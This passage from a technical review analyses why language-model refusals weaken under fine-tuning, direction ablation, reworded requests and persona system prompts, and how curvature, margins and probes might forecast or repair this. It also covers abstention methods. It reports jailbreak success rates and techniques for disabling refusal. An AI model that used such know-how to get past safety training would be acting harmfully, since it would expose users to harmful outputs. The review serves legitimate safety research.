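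After a training time t, x is about t and y is about −0.1t². The refusal loss is then about 0.5t⁴, which is 0.03 at t = 0.5, 0.5 at t = 1 and 8 at t = 2. Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by about 16, so refusal can weaken slowly at first and then seem to fail suddenly.

For a full network, Springer and colleagues write the movement of the weights as

−tg + (t²/2)Hg

where g is the initial gradient of the fine-tuning loss and H is its Hessian. The second term can point into the sensitive directions even when g does not. They conclude that the refusal loss grows at least in proportion to λγ²t⁴, where λ is the curvature in the sensitive directions and γ is the strength of the coupling. If so, a defence that removes the harmful part of the gradient once, at the start, will fail later.

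The quartic law doesn't follow from the bounds as stated. The error in the approximation ½δᵀFδ can grow as the cube of the distance moved, and therefore as t³. For small t, t³ is larger than t⁴, so the error could cancel the predicted damage. The toy example avoids this problem only because its refusal loss is exactly quadratic. A proof for real networks would need a further condition on the error. The damage that Springer and colleagues call inevitable is inevitable only for models and tasks that meet the three conditions.

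### Evidence for the theory

Springer and colleagues tested the low-rank condition by estimating F separately for each module from 100 safe answers. The eigenvalues fell off steeply, but part of this result comes from the method, because a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, whatever the size of the module.

They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the change in a module's weights after random projection to 4,096 numbers. A language model graded the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. These are the grades after all weights had been trained:

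| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen for harmful-looking gradients | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 |

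The overlap score was high for the financial, medical and openly harmful data and low for the three benign sets, but it did not single out the chosen Alpaca examples. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship with harmfulness. Two LoRA runs on benign data left LLaMA's grade at 1.10, no worse than before.

The overlap score can be computed only after fine-tuning, because its formula contains Δ, the change in weights, although Springer and colleagues present it as a way to assess risk in advance. It could therefore save researchers from having to test refusals, but not from having to train the model. The score also grows with the square of the distance the weights move, so it may partly measure how much they changed rather than in which direction.

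None of these experiments tests the most distinctive part of the theory. Springer and colleagues didn't measure γ, which they consider too computationally demanding, and they didn't check in their main experiments whether damage grows as t⁴.

### A broad basin with steep sides in a few directions

A model can have a wide safety basin by Peng and colleagues' test and still lose refusal after a small weight change in the wrong direction, so the basin is compatible with a theory in which small changes destroy refusal. The test moves the weights in random directions, and as in the capability basins described earlier, a random move has almost no component along the few steep directions. Springer and colleagues prove that if refusal depends on d directions out of n, a random change has only about d/n of its squared length in those directions.

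In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) subtracted the weights of the base Llama-2-7B model from those of the chat model to get an "alignment direction". Refusal survived large changes to the weights along this direction but failed after small changes in the direction of harmful fine-tuning. They call this pattern a "narrow safety basin".

They attribute the danger to movement at right angles to the alignment direction, but this can't be the whole explanation. In a space with billions of dimensions, almost every direction is nearly at right angles to any given one, including the random directions in which refusal survives. Penalising such movement during LoRA fine-tuning on data that was up to 20% harmful cut the average rate of harmful answers from 21.5% to 4.1%, with no loss of accuracy on the task. Because the penalty applies to almost any change in the weights, it may work largely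 by keeping them close to their starting values.

Protecting a fixed set of weights does not seem to be enough to preserve refusal. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) describes earlier studies in which researchers found sparse sets of weights that refusal depended on and froze them during fine-tuning, but the models still lost refusal. This is consistent with Springer and colleagues' account, in which the sensitive directions can rotate as the rest of the network changes.

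### Flatter refusals that still break

Flattening the loss on refusals came with only modest protection against later training in an experiment by Guo and colleagues. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra training on about 10,000 refusals. In most layers, the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix for refusals, a measure of sharpness, fell about a hundredfold, and the compliance rate on HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests, dropped to zero. Training on 100 harmless Alpaca examples then raised that rate to 59.6%, compared with 75.4% for the model without the extra refusal training.

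Guo and colleagues measured the drop in sharpness on refusals from the same set they had used for training, so it may mostly reflect the model's growing confidence, as with image classifiers.

After the Alpaca training, the largest eigenvalue rose elevenfold in one module of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for a science quiz. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises harmful requests but that its last layers no longer turn this into refusal. As evidence, they copied the last layer's internal state from the original model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 97% of the gap between refusal and compliance logits. This is weak evidence that the damage is in the last layers, because the logits are computed almost directly from that state, so copying it would restore the original answer wherever the damage had occurred.

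They also tried two alternatives to ordinary fine-tuning. ASAM is a version of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) that scales the perturbation of each weight to that weight's size. LoRA restricts which weight changes are possible, rather than optimising for flatness. The table shows compliance rates for models that had the extra refusal training.

| Model | Alpaca examples | Ordinary | ASAM | LoRA |
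|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 59.6% | 42.1% | 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,000 | 67.6% | 49.4% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 67.5% | 24.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,000 | 57.6% | 34.2% | 16.7% |

ASAM helped in all four rows, but LoRA helped more. For the Qwen model without extra refusal training, ASAM was slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning at 5,000 examples (60.3% against 57.9%). The three methods also used different batch sizes, and LoRA had its own learning rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate flatness. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 examples was unusually destructive here, also cutting Llama's score on MMLU's general-knowledge questions from 63% to 47%. LoRA left that score intact, which suggests that limiting the overall change to the weights protects refusal at least as well as seeking a flat region.

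### Flattening only the weights that refusal depends on

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, apply SAM to the training that teaches refusal in the first place. They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows a model pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Their method, ShaPO, flattens the loss only for neurons that seem important for safety:

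1. Train a linear classifier, called a probe, to distinguish safe from unsafe answers by the model's last-layer features.
2. Compare the probe's direction with the vector that each neuron adds to the model's internal state.
3. Select the 1% of neurons whose vectors match it most closely.
4. At regular intervals during training, take a SAM step that perturbs only these neurons' weights.

Fewer than 0.5% of the neurons accounted for over 80% of the worst-case rise in loss, far more than the same number of randomly chosen neurons did. This supports the idea that refusal depends on a small part of the network.

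The gain from flattening only that part is small. The table shows how often LLaMA-3-8B gave unsafe answers, according to two automated judges. The new benchmarks are four sets of requests from outside the training source.

| Neurons flattened | Training source, judge A | Training source, judge B | New benchmarks, judge A | New benchmarks, judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain DPO) | 26.6% | 14.4% | 28.8% | 16.9% |
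| Random | 26.9% | 14.3% | 28.6% | 16.9% |
| All | 25.6% | 13.0% | 26.8% | 15.1% |
| Selected by the probe | 27.3% | 13.9% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Selective flattening beat uniform flattening by 0.5 and 1.0 points on the new benchmarks but did worse on requests like those in training. In the main results, ShaPO gave 2.8% unsafe answers and DPO gave 26.6%. Most of that difference must come from something other than flattening, since plain DPO with selective flattening still gave 27.3%. The main version of ShaPO appears to build on Dr.DPO, a DPO variant designed for mislabelled preferences, which gave 4.4% unsafe answers by itself.

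Yang, Tao and colleagues also report that flatter versions of LLaMA-3-8B were safer. For the base model, DPO, Dr.DPO and ShaPO versions, the largest Hessian eigenvalue was 25.2, 15.0, 9.5 and 6.2, and the share of comparisons won on safety was 43%, 69%, 83% and 85%. These are successively better versions of one model, so many things changed along with sharpness. Confidence could again explain the result, because the curvature of a DPO loss shrinks as the model separates preferred from rejected answers more clearly. The main experiments test new requests and mislabelled training data, but don't include fine-tuning the finished models to see whether the flatter ones keep refusing.

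### Restoring refusal afterwards

Bach and colleagues use curvature to repair a model after fine-tuning. They raise the loss on harmful examples while keeping the loss on the user's task within 0.1 of its previous value. The weight update is

H⁻¹∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and H is the Hessian of the loss on the user's task. Multiplying by H⁻¹ shrinks the update in directions where the task loss curves steeply.

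Suppose a model has two weights, the task loss has curvature 100 in the first and 1 in the second, and the gradient on harmful examples is (1, 1). A plain gradient step that raises the harmful loss by 0.1 changes the weights by (0.05, 0.05) and raises the task loss by 0.126. The curvature-aware step, about (0.001, 0.099), raises the harmful loss by the same amount but the task loss by only 0.005. For real models, Bach and colleagues approximate H⁻¹ from a series of gradients and change only the LoRA matrices.

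They tested the method on models fine-tuned on Dolly. The rates below are the share of 382 AdvBench requests that got harmful responses. SaLoRA is an existing method that tries to protect refusal during fine-tuning.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After SaLoRA | After restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.4% | 25.5% | 8.1% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 24.7% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
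| Llama-2 7B | 0% | 21.4% | 0% | 0% |

Restoration raised the loss on the original task slightly, by 0.1 to 0.2. Performance on mathematics recovered or improved in all three models.

Bach and colleagues attribute the success to the loss landscape being preserved during fine-tuning. Across harmful examples, the losses before and after fine-tuning had correlations of 0.85 to 0.99, compared with −0.47 to 0.86 for other data. But correlation doesn't measure changes that affect all examples equally. If fine-tuning halved the loss on every harmful answer, making each one much more likely, the correlation would still be 1.

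Simpler repairs also work well. Guo and colleagues brought the compliance rate back to zero with ten safety examples after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and with 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. In one Llama model, starting the answer with "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without training. Refusal is therefore easy to restore in these models, with or without using curvature. The restoration study doesn't test whether curvature can predict which models will lose refusal.

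### Forecasts and diagnoses

Researchers have to forecast vulnerability from measurements made before fine-tuning, then check the forecast on models that they fine-tune in the same way. Of the measures in this table, only VISAGE has had such a test.

| Measure | When researchers measured it | What they compared |
|---|---|---|
| VISAGE | Before fine-tuning | Two models |
| Overlap score | After fine-tuning | Seven datasets on each of two models |
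| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | After safety training, with no later fine-tuning | Four versions of one model |
| Separation of harmful and harmless requests | After fine-tuning | 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models |

The results for ASAM and ShaPO show that seeking flatness during training can reduce unsafe answers somewhat, but they don't establish that the flatter of two finished models will keep its refusals longer.

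The separation in the last row comes from Cao and colleagues and resembles a feature margin more than a sharpness measure. For each original model, they trained linear probes to tell harmful from harmless requests, then applied the same probes to its fine-tuned versions. The separation is the distance between the two groups' average probe scores, divided by the spread within the groups.

At the last token of the request, this separation stayed between 97% and 113% of its original value in all 138 versions, even in one that complied with 92% of harmful requests, so the models still represented harmful and harmless requests differently. At the last token before the answer begins, the separation fell to a median of 38% of its original value in versions with weakened refusal and 87% in the rest. Across all versions, the separation at this later token had a rank correlation of −0.87 with the rise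 in compliance.

This is a much broader comparison than any of the geometric studies offers, but it detects damage that has already happened. It might still give an early warning. In runs that ended with weakened refusal, the median separation had fallen to 50% after 25 of the 200 training steps, when compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points. Those figures exclude the runs that kept refusal, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

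## Refusal and abstention when the input changes

Refusal can also fail while a model's weights stay the same, for example when someone rewords a request or changes the instructions that come before it. Similarly, a small change to a question can make a model answer when it should have abstained. A simple way to analyse both behaviours is to treat each as a comparison between a score and a threshold.

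### A score and a threshold

Suppose a model gives each request a score s and declines if s is above a threshold t. For refusal, the score measures how harmful the request seems. For abstention, it measures the model's doubt about its answer. The margin of the decision is |s − t|. If a change to the input adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the score, the decision flips with probability

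Φ(−|s − t|/σ)

This is the earlier formula for a flat decision boundary, with a difference between scores in place of a distance between inputs.

If the threshold is 5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a harmful request with a score of 8 gets an answer 0.1% of the time, and one with a score of 5.5 gets an answer 31% of the time. The model refuses a harmless request with a score of 4.5 31% of the time. Doubling the standard deviation raises the error rate proportionally much more at a score of 8 (from 0.1% to 6.7%) than at a score of 5.5 (from 31% to 40%).

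The formula can't show whether the score itself is wrong. If the model gives a harmful request a score of 2, it answers, and it almost always still answers when noise is added. The formula also assumes that the noise averages to zero, but an attacker looks for changes that lower the score. If a rewording lowers the score by 2.5 on top of the usual noise, the request that started at 8 gets an answer 31% of the time.

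### Asking the same question twenty times

Some decisions flip even when the input stays the same, because chat models usually sample each token according to its probability. Before sampling, the model divides all the logits by a setting called temperature, T. Suppose the first token decides whether the model refuses, and the refusing token's logit is higher than the answering token's by m. The chance of an answer is then 1/(1 + e^(m/T)). For m = 2, this is 12% at a temperature of 1, 5% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.3. Here m is the margin and T is the noise level, as in the threshold formula, although the curve has a slightly different shape.

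Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with roughly 8 to 12 billion parameters, running each request at four temperatures with five random seeds each. Another language model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 attempts. At a temperature of 1, 13% to 24% of requests received different labels across seeds.

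At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, 5% to 12% still changed. Larsen attributes these changes to hardware rounding differences and inconsistent labelling, so part of the instability at higher temperatures probably has the same causes.

Most of the unstable requests involved debatable harm. Of 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89% had fewer than 16 matching labels out of 20, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. This fits the threshold model, in which decisions with small margins flip most often.

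Larsen also found that requests with higher compliance rates had less stable labels, with rank correlations from −0.47 to −0.70. This is weaker evidence because the correlation partly follows from how stability and compliance are defined. A request that the model refuses all 20 times has perfect stability and no compliance, so the first few compliant answers must lower its stability.

### The refusal direction as a margin

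Measuring a refusal margin requires finding the score inside the model. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a good candidate in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. As a model processes a request, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an internal state. The team averaged these states over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. When they removed this direction from the internal states, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests, including one for the health benefits of yoga, which a model declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

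A state's position along this direction is a single number, which can serve as the score. If the state is (3, 1) and the direction is (0.8, 0.6), the position is 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3. If the boundary between refusal and compliance is at position 1, the margin is 2. Like the feature margin, this margin is a distance inside the network, not between inputs.

As with an image classifier, random noise should reduce this margin much less than a deliberate change of the same size. Arditi and colleagues saw a similar contrast in a Qwen model with 1.8 billion weights. When they added random text to 128 harmful requests, the requests' positions along the refusal direction stayed high. When they added text designed to defeat refusal, the positions moved close to those of harmless requests. They tested only one such text on one model.

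They also caution that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. The finding also depends on the model having learned to refuse. In *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026), removing a direction from one model made it stop refusing all 572 harmful test requests, and adding one made it refuse 99.5% of harmless requests. But two SmolLM2 models refused only 6% and 48% of harmful requests to begin with, and no candidate direction made either refuse even half of the harmless ones.

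### Different reasons for declining

Models also decline requests that are incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities, which is closer to abstention than to refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of declined request. The cosine similarity between two directions is typically 0.4 to 0.6. At a cosine of 0.5, moving a state 2 units along one direction moves it only 1 unit along the other.

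Removing the safety direction almost eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete, ambiguous or unsupported requests. Position along the safety direction is therefore an incomplete measure of the margin between answering and declining these requests.

Adding any of the 11 directions increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, and the effect was much the same across directions. The choice of direction mostly changed the wording of the refusals, such as whether they included a policy citation or a request for missing details. In the threshold model, this is like adding a constant to every score, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold and doesn't make harmful requests easier to tell from harmless ones.

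The position where researchers measure the score also matters. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* that an earlier pattern of activity linked to refusal often persists when an attack suppresses the signal at the final position, so a margin measured only there can miss it. Position also mattered in Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models.

### Changing the context around an attack

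A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. Researchers usually measure its success rate with the model in its default setting, although developers often add their own instructions. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the jailbreaks fixed and changed only the system prompt. They used five personas, none designed to affect safety, based on the "Big Five" personality traits, such as openness and agreeableness.

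The study tested seven open models with three existing attacks on 50 harmful requests. The temperature was 0, and GPT-4 judged whether each attack had succeeded. Without an attack, no harmful request succeeded in any context. With an attack, at least one persona raised the success rate above the default in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. The table gives the results for the attack with the largest changes.

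| Model | Success rate, default context | Range across five personas |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2% | 10% to 58% |
| Llama-2-13B | 14% | 6% to 38% |
| Llama-3-8B | 88% | 72% to 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 38% to 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 90% to 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 92% to 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 94% to 98% |

Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B look equally vulnerable in the default context, but a persona can lower the attack success rate much further in Llama-3.1-8B. No persona was consistently safe or dangerous. In Llama-2-7B, one persona raised the success rate of one attack by 56 points but raised the rates of the other two by 4 and 0 points.

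The largest increase may not generalise. On two other sets of harmful requests, scored by searching for refusal phrases, the same attack never succeeded against Llama-2-7B in any of the six contexts. A persona's wording also affects the success rate. Park and colleagues wrote ten close paraphrases of each persona for Llama-2-13B. The personas ranked in the same order, but the paraphrases succeeded 6 to 17 points more often on average than the original wording.

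The team also tried 15 ordinary roles that users had shared online, such as tutor or software engineer. Success rates ranged from 4% to 64% in Llama-2-13B and from 10% to 86% in Llama-2-7B. The two models' rankings of the roles were almost unrelated (Kendall's tau of about −0.05), so a developer couldn't use one model's results to choose a safe role for the other.

Noise that averages to zero is a poor model of such changes, because a new context can shift the scores of many requests in the same direction. The success rate then depends on how many of those requests have margins smaller than the shift.

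### Reading the outcome from the internal state

Park and colleagues then tested whether a model's internal state just before it answers predicts whether an attack will succeed. They ran one attack on Llama-2-13B with the 50 requests in all six contexts, and trained a linear probe on the resulting 300 examples to separate successes from failures. The probe's direction comes from attack outcomes, so it may differ from the direction that Arditi and colleagues computed from harmful and harmless requests.

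The probe had an AUROC of 0.971 to 0.976, depending on the layer. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The success rates imply 56 successes and 244 failures, and the best probe correctly ordered about 97.6% of the 13,664 success-failure pairs.

The team tested the probe on examples held out from training, but each request appears in six contexts. Unless the team held out all six versions together, some of this accuracy could come from the probe recognising requests it saw in training and having learned which ones tend to succeed.

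Contexts with higher average scores also had higher success rates, with a correlation of 0.94. Some correlation is expected if a probe gives successes higher scores than failures, because a context with more successes will then usually have a higher average.

A stronger test is to apply the probe to contexts it wasn't trained on. For the 15 user-shared roles, the AUROC fell to 0.890 and the correlation with success rates fell to 0.61. The margin carries over to new contexts, but less reliably. Park and colleagues say their results don't establish a causal role for this direction. Testing that would require moving the internal state along the direction and checking whether the outcomes change.

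### Predicting susceptibility from answers alone

A rival approach ignores curvature, margins and internal states altogether. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, compared 82 models from 24 providers by the text of their answers:

1. Send the same prompts to every model.
2. Use a separate model to convert each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its content.
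3. Place the models on a map, so that models with similar answers are close together.
4. Predict a new model's susceptibility from its position and the known jailbreak success rates of the others.

A full evaluation used 2,622 prompts. The researchers tried to identify the most susceptible quarter of models with only 50 prompts. They excluded three models with incomplete answers and repeatedly split the other 79 into 50 models for training and 29 for testing. Their best AUPRC was 0.94, compared with about 0.25 for random guessing. AUPRC summarises the share of flagged models that are truly susceptible as the flagging rule becomes less strict.

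The 0.94 comes from combining the map with a direct count of successful jailbreaks among the 50 prompts. The count had 84% of the weight on average, and the map alone scored 0.87. A count over 50 prompts is already fairly accurate. If a model's true jailbreak success rate is 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points with 50 prompts, compared with 22 points with five. Adding the map to the count reduced the average prediction error by 5.2 points with five prompts but by only 0.3 points with 50.

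Harmless prompts were about as useful for placing the models on the map as a typical category of harmful prompts. The map therefore seems to reflect how a model answers in general, which happens to be related to its susceptibility.

The method also worked on 100 versions of one small Gemma model that differed only in their system prompts. Their jailbreak success rates ranged from 22% to 80%, which supports Park and colleagues' finding that context matters. With 50 prompts, the AUPRC was 0.86.

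This test is much broader than VISAGE's comparison of two models. But VISAGE is meant to forecast refusal after fine-tuning, whereas Helm and colleagues predict how a model currently responds to jailbreaks. They didn't compare their map with any measure of sharpness or margin, so it is unknown whether such a measure would improve the predictions.

### Abstaining partway through an answer

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces threshold rules for abstention to Chow, who in 1970 weighed the penalty for errors against the penalty for declining to answer. If a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and an abstention has a penalty of 0.2, answering is better when the chance of being wrong is below 20%. Lowering this threshold leaves more questions unanswered but should make the remaining answers more accurate.

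Most abstention methods for language models apply either before the model starts writing or after it finishes. The method in *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) checks at every token whether to stop. A small network uses the model's internal state to estimate the probability that the final answer will be right, and the model stops as soon as this estimate falls below a threshold. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and handing the problem to a person is worth 0.4. If the chance of success drops to 0.3, stopping is worth more than continuing.

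The team proved that, with exact probabilities, this rule never does worse on average than always finishing the answer. But it can do worse than waiting for a fixed number of tokens if attempts that look hopeless often recover.

Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B were tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The table shows accuracy on the problems that the models still answered after abstaining on 90% of OlympiadBench.

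| Model | No abstention | Best rival method | Deciding at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 75% | 91% |

On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 87% or 88% without abstention to 92% with abstention on 10% of questions and 99% with abstention on 90%. With the same approach, Qwen gave no toxic responses when it abstained on 30% of prompts likely to elicit them, whereas the best rival method had to abstain on 60%.

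### Only the ranking of scores matters

Davidov and colleagues choose the threshold to produce a desired abstention rate, so the accuracy of the remaining answers depends only on how the estimated success probabilities rank the problems. If three problems have estimates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the model must abstain on one, it abstains on the last. Squaring the estimates gives 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, which doesn't change that choice. They confirmed this with three transformations that preserve the ranking, and the accuracy curves were identical.

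The model's estimates of its chance of success matter if a developer sets the threshold directly, for example by having the model abstain whenever the estimate is below 40%. A model that overestimates all its chances would then abstain too rarely, even if it ranks the inputs perfectly from least to most likely to succeed.

Noise in the estimates can change the ranking. The team tested this by adding Gaussian noise. When the noise was as large as the spread of the attempts' lowest estimates, accuracy on GSM8K fell by about 1 to 2%, and when it was twice as large, by about 7 to 9%. OlympiadBench was more sensitive, although the text gives no figure. Abstention still improved accuracy at every noise level tested.

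Davidov and colleagues attribute the difference to smaller margins on harder problems, where less noise is enough to change the order of the estimates. But accuracy also has further to fall on harder problems. If noise made the ranking completely random, accuracy would return to its level without abstention. At 90% abstention, that would be a drop of at most 11 or 12 points on GSM8K but 48 points for either model on OlympiadBench. A loss of 7 to 9 points on GSM8K would therefore erase most of the gain from abstention, even though accuracy would remain high.

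This experiment perturbs the score rather than the wording of the problem, so it doesn't measure how much a typo or an irrelevant sentence would change the estimate. In the closest test of a new kind of input, a network trained on one set of problems made decisions on the other. Training on GSM8K and testing on OlympiadBench caused almost no loss in performance, and the reverse caused slightly more. The method still outperformed all the methods it was compared with in both cases.

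### Abstaining near a decision boundary

An image classifier can likewise abstain when its feature margin is small. In the cat-and-dog classifier, which has no hidden layers, the feature margin equals the input margin, so it is 1.41 for the picture at (3, 1). Suppose the classifier abstains whenever the margin is below 0.5, and noise with standard deviation 0.5 is added to each input. Without abstention, it would call this picture a dog 0.23% of the time. With abstention, it does so only 0.007% of the time, because the noise has to move the picture at least 0.5 past the boundary, but it also abstains on 3.4% of the noisy copies.

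For the adversarially trained image classifiers that Ngnawé and colleagues found to be margin-consistent, a rule like this would catch many inputs vulnerable to attack. Davidov and colleagues' score has a different purpose, because they trained a small network on examples to predict which answers were right. An answer with a large feature margin is stable but could still be wrong.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measures how much this problem limits abstention in language models, using 5,537 answers from a Mistral model and 6,965 from a Qwen model, all given with a confidence of at least 0.95. Abstaining on the 20% that seemed most doubtful raised accuracy by only 3.1 to 5.5 percentage points. The best score for telling confident errors from confident right answers had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73. Checking whether the model gave the same answer repeatedly did no better than chance, because the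 models consistently repeated their mistakes. In the threshold model, these mistakes have large margins, so noise would rarely expose them.

### Sharpness and the quality of abstention

No study appears to have tested whether Hessian sharpness predicts how well different language models abstain. There is reason to doubt that it would, because abstention at a fixed rate depends on how a model ranks its own answers, whereas sharpness is usually one number for the whole model. Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by 10 can change its sharpness enormously without changing how its answers rank by logit margin.

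Mason-Williams and colleagues' results on image classifiers don't settle the question either. Their sharpest networks were often the best calibrated, but a well-calibrated model can still be bad at abstaining. For example, a model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't be used to choose which questions to skip.

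A test on language models would also have to separate how well a model abstains from how well it answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) attributes most of the apparent advantage of abstention-trained models to better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain. Sharpness could likewise seem to predict abstention only because it varies with accuracy.

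The choice of abstention score is another difficulty. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) notes that researchers haven't agreed on how to compute one from the probabilities of a sequence of tokens, and that small changes to the examples in a prompt can outweigh the effect under study. A fair comparison would need to use the same score and prompts for every model, and models that answer about equally well.
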